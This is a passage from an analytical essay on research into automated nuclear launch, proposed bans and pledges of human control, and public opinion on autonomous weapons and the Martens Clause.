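The accident results also complicate the theory. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident might push the target to back down, but a system that might fire by mistake endangers Britain whether or not Britain gives in. In the September 2023 experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear strike by about the same amount whether NATO crossed the line or not. Backing down therefore reduced the perceived risk no more with an automated system than with Putin in control. Respondents may have assumed that giving in would end the crisis and get the system switched off, or they may have found the automated system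 more frightening.

The effects are also modest. Between 42 and 47 percent of citizens in the September 2023 experiment supported defying the threat, even though it was nuclear. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this partly to NATO's mutual defence commitment to Estonia and partly to a belief that Russia was bluffing. Among the MPs, replacing a vague warning with an explicit threat under human control moved answers 0.39 points toward backing down on a seven-point scale, and automating the explicit threat added only 0.18.

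### Bluffing and the decision to automate

In a real crisis, one of the largest obstacles for a leader would be getting the target to believe him. The scenario removed that obstacle. Respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real target would have reason to doubt such a claim, because governments rarely like giving up control of important decisions. The claim would also be hard to prove, because a state is very unlikely to share source code that an enemy could search for weaknesses. If automation helps a threat succeed, a leader also has an incentive to claim falsely that he has automated, since he would get the benefit without the danger.

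Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge the problem in their August article, but think a claim to have automated nuclear launch could still be believable. Recent progress in AI makes such a system technically plausible. A leader who is losing a war may look desperate enough to use one, and an autocrat who distrusts his generals might prefer a machine. Announcing the system publicly would put the leader's reputation at stake, and spies or intercepted messages might show whether the claim is true. Schwartz and Horowitz add that even a reasonable possibility that the system is on could make the target consider backing down.

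The experiments did not test that last point, because they never varied how sure respondents were. A threat that shifts opinion by nine to 13 points when intelligence agencies vouch for it would probably have less effect when the agencies are divided. *Delegating Destruction* is more cautious on this than the magazine article and leaves the role of uncertainty to future research.

Respondents also answered as the targets of a threat and were not asked whether Britain should build such a system. The results show a possible benefit to the state making the threat, but they do not measure the loss of control and risk of accidents its leaders would take on. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to have a political downside, by making respondents feel more threatened and more supportive of military spending. Neither effect was significant in the September 2023 experiment,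 perhaps because any nuclear threat had already pushed those answers close to their limit. Even so, because automation did not change how credible MPs found the threat, Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited", and they think most leaders are unlikely to do it.

It is not known whether the results apply to conventional autonomous weapons, and Schwartz and Horowitz leave the question to future work. There is reason to expect a smaller effect. Automation makes a nuclear threat more believable because a person would have a strong reason not to carry it out. A threat to shoot down an intruding aircraft is already believable with a human in charge, so automation would add less.

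### The proposed ban

In the August article, Schwartz and Horowitz recommend a multilateral agreement that prohibits automated nuclear launch. It would be legally binding, include nuclear powers beyond the United States and China, and require each member to write the prohibition into its domestic law. They also want governments to declare in advance that they will penalize any state they find building such a system, for example with economic sanctions. They recommend that nuclear powers strengthen their second-strike forces, the weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, and that NATO use war games to rehearse its response to an automated threat.

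Schwartz and Horowitz concede that compliance would be "extremely challenging, if not impossible, to verify". Inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between a launch system that waits for a human and one that doesn't may be a few lines of code, which a state can change after the inspectors leave. They argue that a formal public commitment would still give a state more to lose by breaking it.

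The strength of this reply depends on why a state automates. A government that only wanted to be sure of retaliating could keep its system secret and break a treaty without consequences until someone found out. But to coerce another state, a government would have to tell that state about the system, and the announcement would be evidence of a breach. Negotiators could also forbid states from claiming to have such a system, which would cover bluffs. Schwartz and Horowitz do not propose this, but checking what states claim would be much easier than checking their software.

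The added consequences of breaking a treaty would matter less to the state in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario, because a Russia that had invaded Estonia would already have broken more important commitments. A treaty could even make Russia's threat more convincing, since a leader who publicly breaks a formal promise shows that he is willing to accept the consequences. Domestic law would constrain a leader most where courts and officials can resist him, and least in the kind of autocracy whose threats Schwartz and Horowitz consider more likely to be believed.

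Sanctions have a similar weakness, since Western governments have already imposed many on Russia. Second-strike forces better address the fear that led to Dead Hand, and Lowther and McGiffin list them among their options. They help less against coercion. Russia already has a large arsenal, yet in the scenario it automates nuclear launch to keep NATO out of Estonia. Britain also has nuclear weapons, but some of its MPs still became more willing to back down.

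The ban has an advantage over Schwartz's proposed treaty on drone transfers. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a country that gives up automated launch benefits even if the others refuse, because it removes one way of starting a nuclear war by accident.

### Existing pledges of human control

The main precedent is a statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary also made this point. The statement is not legally binding and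 has no means of enforcement. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that President Trump had not rescinded it, "as far as we know".

According to *Delegating Destruction*, Britain and France have also made some level of public commitment to human control, but Russia, the country that Schwartz and Horowitz worry about most, has not made even an informal pledge.

The wording of these pledges matters as much as how many states make them. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a president who ordered a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would not have violated it. The operators of Dead Hand arguably would not have violated it either, because an official in the bunker made the final decision. The ban that Schwartz and Horowitz want might also not cover Dead Hand, since they define automated launch as launch by a system that needs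 no further human intervention.

The first version of the Political Declaration, which the United States unveiled in February 2023, went further by calling for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The word "informing" could have extended the rule to early warning. The drafters dropped the clause before the final text of November 2023, and Steene and Jenks do not explain why.

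In September 2024, the Seoul summit on military AI produced a non-binding document with similar language, calling for human control and involvement in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons (Fortune, 2024). China did not sign it, but two months later Xi agreed to the narrower wording in Lima. China may object less to the principle than to a broad text or to that forum. If so, a short agreement between nuclear powers would be a better option than a clause in a larger declaration.

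US and Chinese experts are already trying to build on the Lima statement. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes a September proposal that starts from the statement's principle and addresses AI systems that interfere with nuclear command networks or launch military cyber operations.

A binding treaty looks harder to get. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a November paper from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania centre that Horowitz directs, says that rebuilding the treaty-based approach of the superpower era is unlikely to work among three nuclear "peers". That view is in tension with his and Schwartz's call for a legally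 binding ban three months earlier, although a single prohibition would constrain states much less than limits on their arsenals. The paper also suggests that agreements covering AI and nuclear weapons together may have better prospects than other measures on either subject. The centre's new project will look for agreements that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept, and will also consider other nuclear powers' views.

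## Whether public opposition can restrain autonomous weapons

If governments won't agree to ban a weapon, their citizens might still make it too unpopular to use. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons think that citizens already object strongly and that the objection carries legal weight. They cite polls as proof that the weapons offend the "public conscience", a phrase from the Martens Clause, an old provision of the laws of war. Schwartz's research on attitudes to weapons deals with nuclear and chemical arms, so most of the direct evidence on autonomous weapons comes from other scholars, including his co-author Horowitz.

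### The Martens Clause

The Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat and lawyer Fyodor Martens, entered the laws of war at the Hague peace conference of 1899. It says that where no treaty applies, civilians and soldiers are still protected by principles derived from established custom, from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience. States repeated the clause in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions and in the preamble to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

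Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. On the narrowest reading, it means only that customary law still applies where no treaty does, so the lack of a treaty ban does not make a new weapon lawful. On the broadest, offending the public conscience is enough to make a weapon unlawful. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way of dealing with fast-changing military technology, but did not conclude that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance. Decades of protest against nuclear weapons did not settle their legality, so polls are unlikely to settle the legality of autonomous weapons.

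The clause may matter more in politics than in court. Rosendorf and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, note that concern for public conscience has driven negotiations to prohibit other weapons, even though interpretations of the clause differ. For public opinion to restrain governments in this way, four things have to be true:

- People object to autonomous weapons.
- They still object when the weapons would be useful, or when a rival has them.
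- Leaders pay a price for ignoring the objection.
- Leaders also pay that price in states that are not democracies.

### How many people object

In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons through the polling firm YouGov. Fifty-five percent opposed the weapons, nearly 40 percent of them strongly, and 53 percent supported the new campaign for a ban (openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*). Later Ipsos polls for Human Rights Watch in several countries found about 61 percent opposed.

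A larger survey gives a milder picture. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, to rate six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from studying satellite images to killing without human intervention. Fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country. But only in Britain did its average rating fall below the middle of the seven-point scale, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

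Wording probably explains much of the difference. The respondents, including 1,000 Americans in January 2026, rated "an AI-controlled defense system" that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield". That description doesn't mention civilians and makes the weapon sound protective. Jungherr and his colleagues acknowledge that the item describes a defensive system and expect an offensive one would have drawn more principled opposition. The campaigners' usual term, "killer robots", biases answers toward opposition. Carpenter has pointed to the same problem in polls on drone strikes, where support falls when the question doesn't presuppose that the strikes are legal and effective.

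The survey also measured principled opposition, for example by asking whether people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who held this view more strongly were less willing to accept fully autonomous killing, but their support for military AI as a whole hardly differed from that of others. Even for autonomous killing, a belief that AI benefits society predicted answers about four times as strongly as principled opposition did. Public opposition to autonomous weapons is therefore narrow, and its size depends on how the question describes them.

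### When the weapons are useful or a rival has them

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested whether arguments for autonomous weapons would reduce opposition to them. He asked a version of Carpenter's question and found 48 percent opposed, 38 percent in favour and the rest unsure. Support was higher among other respondents, who were told that the weapons would protect American troops or that they would be more effective than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put the weapons in breach of the Martens Clause.

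Carpenter replied on the academic blog Duck of Minerva that leading questions can produce almost any answer. Horowitz had tested arguments for the weapons but no arguments against them, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions. She also thought he had measured the wrong thing, because conscience concerns what people think is right, and he had asked them to think about military advantage. In her survey, people had explained their answers in their own words. Opponents tended to cite moral principles, while most supporters wanted to protect their country's forces.

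Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He argued that most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their first answer may not be a settled opinion, and politicians will shape what they come to think. He added that unprompted questions are also flawed, because someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too.

Carpenter's question is better for finding people's moral starting point, but Horowitz's test is more useful for predicting restraint, because a government that wants the weapons will argue for them. His result probably overstates how easily the government would persuade the public, since opponents would argue back in a real debate. Carpenter also observed that half of Horowitz's respondents still opposed the weapons after hearing the favourable case. That is slightly more than the 48 percent who opposed them without hearing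 it, so the two figures may come from questions that are not directly comparable.

Rosendorf and his colleagues isolated the effect of accuracy on public support for autonomous drones. In June 2022 they told 999 Americans about a UN-backed force planning to strike a suspected Boko Haram training camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could use a drone with a remote pilot or one that chose its own target. With no information about errors, only 7 percent of respondents preferred the autonomous drone. When they were told that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled, which implies support of roughly 13 percent. When the piloted drone was described as modestly more error-prone, the odds rose about another tenfold, which implies support of about 60 percent.

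Answers from a separate group of 300 Americans help explain the jump. Without being given any figures, they guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55 percent of the time and the piloted one about 37 percent. Much of the opposition therefore seems to rest on a belief about accuracy that better technology could change. But accuracy does not explain all of it. People who thought the two drones equally risky still tended to choose the piloted one, and a large accuracy advantage for the autonomous drone won over few more people than a small one. Telling respondents that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference.

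These respondents chose between two drones for one strike. A person could choose the more accurate drone and still want a treaty that bans both sides from having it.

The result about accuracy does not seem limited to Americans. Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, which Peace Research Center Prague summarized in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Information about targeting errors had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which makes it less likely that the Boko Haram scenario inflated support.

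Moral conviction does not necessarily make opposition permanent. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, distinguish how strongly people hold a moral view from whether that view concerns the nature of the weapon or its results. In two large American surveys, they found that moral conviction was common but that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. For example, someone may feel sure that autonomous weapons are wrong because they would kill bystanders. Evidence that the weapons kill fewer bystanders could change that person's mind about them without weakening the person's objection to killing bystanders.

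The evidence about rivals is less direct. Jungherr and his colleagues found that in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were more supportive of military AI. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, contrary to what the researchers had expected. One possible explanation, they suggest, is that people who think AI is dangerous don't want to face an enemy who has it when their own army does not. The survey was conducted at a single point in time, so it cannot show that fear of a rival causes support. If it does, opposition would be weakest during an arms race, when campaigners would most need it.

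### Whether leaders pay for ignoring the public

Schwartz relies on experiments with politicians to show that public opinion matters. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public supported it, and that they feared the political consequences of defying voters. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia found that information about public opinion also changed the views of British parliamentarians. These studies are good evidence that elected politicians take public opinion into account, but they concern foreign policy decisions that voters notice, such as whether to fight, while a decision to let a drone's software choose among targets may never reach the news.

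Schwartz also cites Joshua Kertzer's comparison of 162 paired experiments on members of the public and elites. In over 98 percent of them, the two groups reacted in the same direction. Surveys of the public are therefore a reasonable but imperfect first guess at how leaders think. In Schwartz and Horowitz's own work on automated nuclear launch, the public saw a greater risk of accidents but MPs did not. Kertzer's result also doesn't show that leaders obey the public. If leaders react as citizens do, they too will probably be more supportive of an autonomous weapon if it makes fewer mistakes.

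Public opinion can also make leaders more willing to use a weapon. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Herzog (2025) describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues reported different levels of public support for nuclear strikes to British parliamentarians and to American and British government employees. Public backing made these policymakers significantly more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country without them, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025).

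Evidence from outside experiments is discouraging for campaigners. Carpenter notes that most Americans opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency, and cites this as proof that public opposition can withstand arguments from necessity. Schwartz uses the same period to show that the norm against torture failed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both can be right, because the government tortured prisoners even though most Americans still objected.

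Partisan loyalty can weaken public opposition to a weapon. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, found that Americans like cluster munitions less than other conventional weapons. Yet when the Biden administration sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, more Democrats came to support the decision than to oppose it, while most Republicans opposed it.

Showing that public opinion restrains non-democracies is even harder, because the studies of politicians come from Israel and Britain, where voters can remove them from office. Both the four-country experiment and the nine-country survey found relatively high support for military AI in China, so Chinese leaders may face little public opposition. Support was also high in Taiwan, which suggests that living in a tense region may matter as much as the political system. Russians can also object to a weapon. Schwartz cites a study by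 Smetana and Michal Onderco in which Russians disapproved of a nuclear attack on NATO more than a conventional one, but the study did not measure whether the Kremlin would face consequences for ignoring that disapproval.

Schwartz's drone research offers little evidence on whether voters held democracies back from acquiring armed drones. He and his co-authors attribute the spread of these drones among non-democracies to Chinese supply. Democracy has not guaranteed restraint on autonomous weapons, since the United States and Israel both oppose a binding treaty.

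### What Schwartz found about nuclear weapons

The nuclear case can show how much a norm against a weapon depends on public support. Some scholars believe using nuclear weapons has become a taboo, so repellent that leaders barely consider it. *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz 2024) tests whether the public would condemn a nuclear strike more if a foreign country carried it out. Schwartz ran four online survey experiments in 2021, changing only the attacker in the scenario.

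| Respondents | Scenario | Approval of the strike |
|---|---|---|
| About 800 Americans | Nuclear strike on an Islamic State atomic weapons laboratory; 1,000 civilians die | 53.8% if American, 54.3% if French; about 40% if Russian, 44% if Pakistani |
| About 900 Americans | Nuclear strike on an Iranian city to force surrender; 100,000 civilians expected to die | 53.7% if American, 48.9% if Israeli |
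| Over 650 Indians | Nuclear strike on the same laboratory | 55.7% if Indian, 54.5% if American; significantly lower if Pakistani |
| Over 900 Americans | Nuclear or conventional strike on the same laboratory | American strike: 62.9% if nuclear, 72.8% if conventional; Russian strike: 16 points lower if nuclear, 23.5 if conventional |

Approval of nuclear use did not differ significantly between a respondent's own country and its allies or partners. Schwartz had wrongly predicted that allies would get less support. He attributes the result to people seeing violence by their own side as a moral way to protect the group. He concludes that public opinion restrains nuclear use less than believers in a nuclear taboo assume, and that governments should therefore be more careful about threats, arms races and abandoning treaties.

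Fewer people preferred a nuclear strike than approved of one. In the Iran experiment, only 40 percent preferred an American nuclear strike to continuing the ground war, and about a third preferred it to withdrawing. Many people would accept a nuclear attack once their leaders had chosen it but would not have chosen it themselves. The scenarios also favored nuclear use, since they offered clear benefits and involved enemies who could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Schwartz defends this design by arguing that a norm's strength can be tested only when breaking it would bring some advantage.

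No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though about half of the respondents would approve in some circumstances. Something other than firm public opposition must therefore explain much of this restraint. Fear of retaliation may be one reason, but Schwartz also collects cases in which American officials expected foreign outrage. Dwight Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that using nuclear weapons over Berlin "would surely cost us our allies". Schwartz acknowledges that such beliefs can restrain leaders even if they are wrong. Campaigners against autonomous weapons could likewise succeed by persuading governments that the weapons would be a diplomatic embarrassment. This approach would work best with governments that need the goodwill of others.

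The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. The norm against nuclear use developed around weapons whose effects everyone could see at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A missile from an autonomous drone leaves the same crater as one from a piloted drone, and outsiders may never learn which kind fired it. Technical progress will not prevent a large nuclear warhead from devastating a city, but it may make autonomous drones more accurate, and accuracy had the largest effect on the opinions of Rosendorf's respondents.

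Schwartz's finding about friends and enemies probably applies better to autonomous weapons, because it also held for conventional weapons. People may condemn a rival's autonomous weapons and excuse their own country's, so domestic opposition would be weakest in the country that has to be restrained. A Russian strike also met more disapproval than an American one, whether nuclear or conventional, so Russia might gain little approval from Americans by keeping a human in charge of its drones.

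Allison and her colleagues offer campaigners more hope. They showed 1,046 Americans military strikes that differed in weapon, expected casualties and effectiveness. Casualties mattered most, but people often backed a less effective or deadlier strike if it used a weapon they disliked less. People can therefore stigmatize a whole category of weapon, regardless of a strike's results. The study did not include autonomous weapons, so it is not known whether people already see them as such a category.

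### Rules graded by risk

Schwartz and Horowitz do not want to treat all military AI alike. In their August 2026 article on nuclear automation, they call the integration of AI into military systems "inevitable". They expect states to buy millions of drones for use in the air, on land and at sea, too many for people to manage without AI. Greater autonomy, with appropriate safeguards, can also protect drones from electronic warfare, because a drone that can operate without a radio link to its pilot is harder to stop by jamming. Some armies steer drones through a cable to avoid jamming, but this has drawbacks. Conventional drones are also far less destructive than nuclear weapons, so a mistake by one would do much less harm.

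Their argument leaves open which safeguards are appropriate. If a drone loses its radio link but can still fly to a tank its pilot has already chosen, it overcomes jamming with a target picked by a human. Jamming alone does not justify letting the drone search for a different tank, or for people. The inevitability of military AI in general also does not make every use of it inevitable.

Their view, applied to the CCW, favours rules that get stricter as the risk rises, although they do not propose such rules themselves. States could prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can predict, tightly limit autonomous attacks where civilians are present, and allow more freedom for systems that shoot down missiles over open sea. This approach would fit the next talks, which the president of the November conference expects to distinguish between forbidden and regulated weapons. It also fits public opinion,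 which is fairly tolerant of military AI except when a machine kills without human oversight.

In the surveys, people accept an autonomous weapon more readily when told that it makes fewer mistakes, but in a real war that information would come from the government that wants to use it. This suggests that graded rules would also need to require states to test error rates in realistic conditions and to show others the results, which the Political Declaration does not call for.

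Supporters of a general ban can reply that a treaty that grades weapons by risk would be easy to evade. A software update could remove a drone's need for human approval, and inspectors would find the change as hard to detect as automated nuclear launch. Even if each weapon poses little risk, the total risk can be large when states buy millions of them. Defensive systems, which a graded treaty might restrict less, have also killed the wrong people. Rosendorf and his colleagues mention several incidents in which the Patriot air defence system mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles.

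The best argument in this reply is that a ban has to come before armies depend on autonomous weapons, because the experiments suggest that people's objections fade once a weapon proves useful. A simple rule against a whole category would also be easier for the public to understand and defend than a scale of permitted risks. Horowitz took his evidence that opinion can change as a reason for caution about what the public conscience demands, but on this argument it is a reason to act quickly.

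A general ban would still have to define autonomous weapons, and some are already in service. Israel's Harpy searches for enemy radar and dives into it without further human input. States that own such weapons are unlikely to give them up, and any one of them can block a CCW text. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably and restricting the rest. Anti-radar weapons could then remain legal under limits, while the ban would cover attacks on people, the use that troubles the public most.
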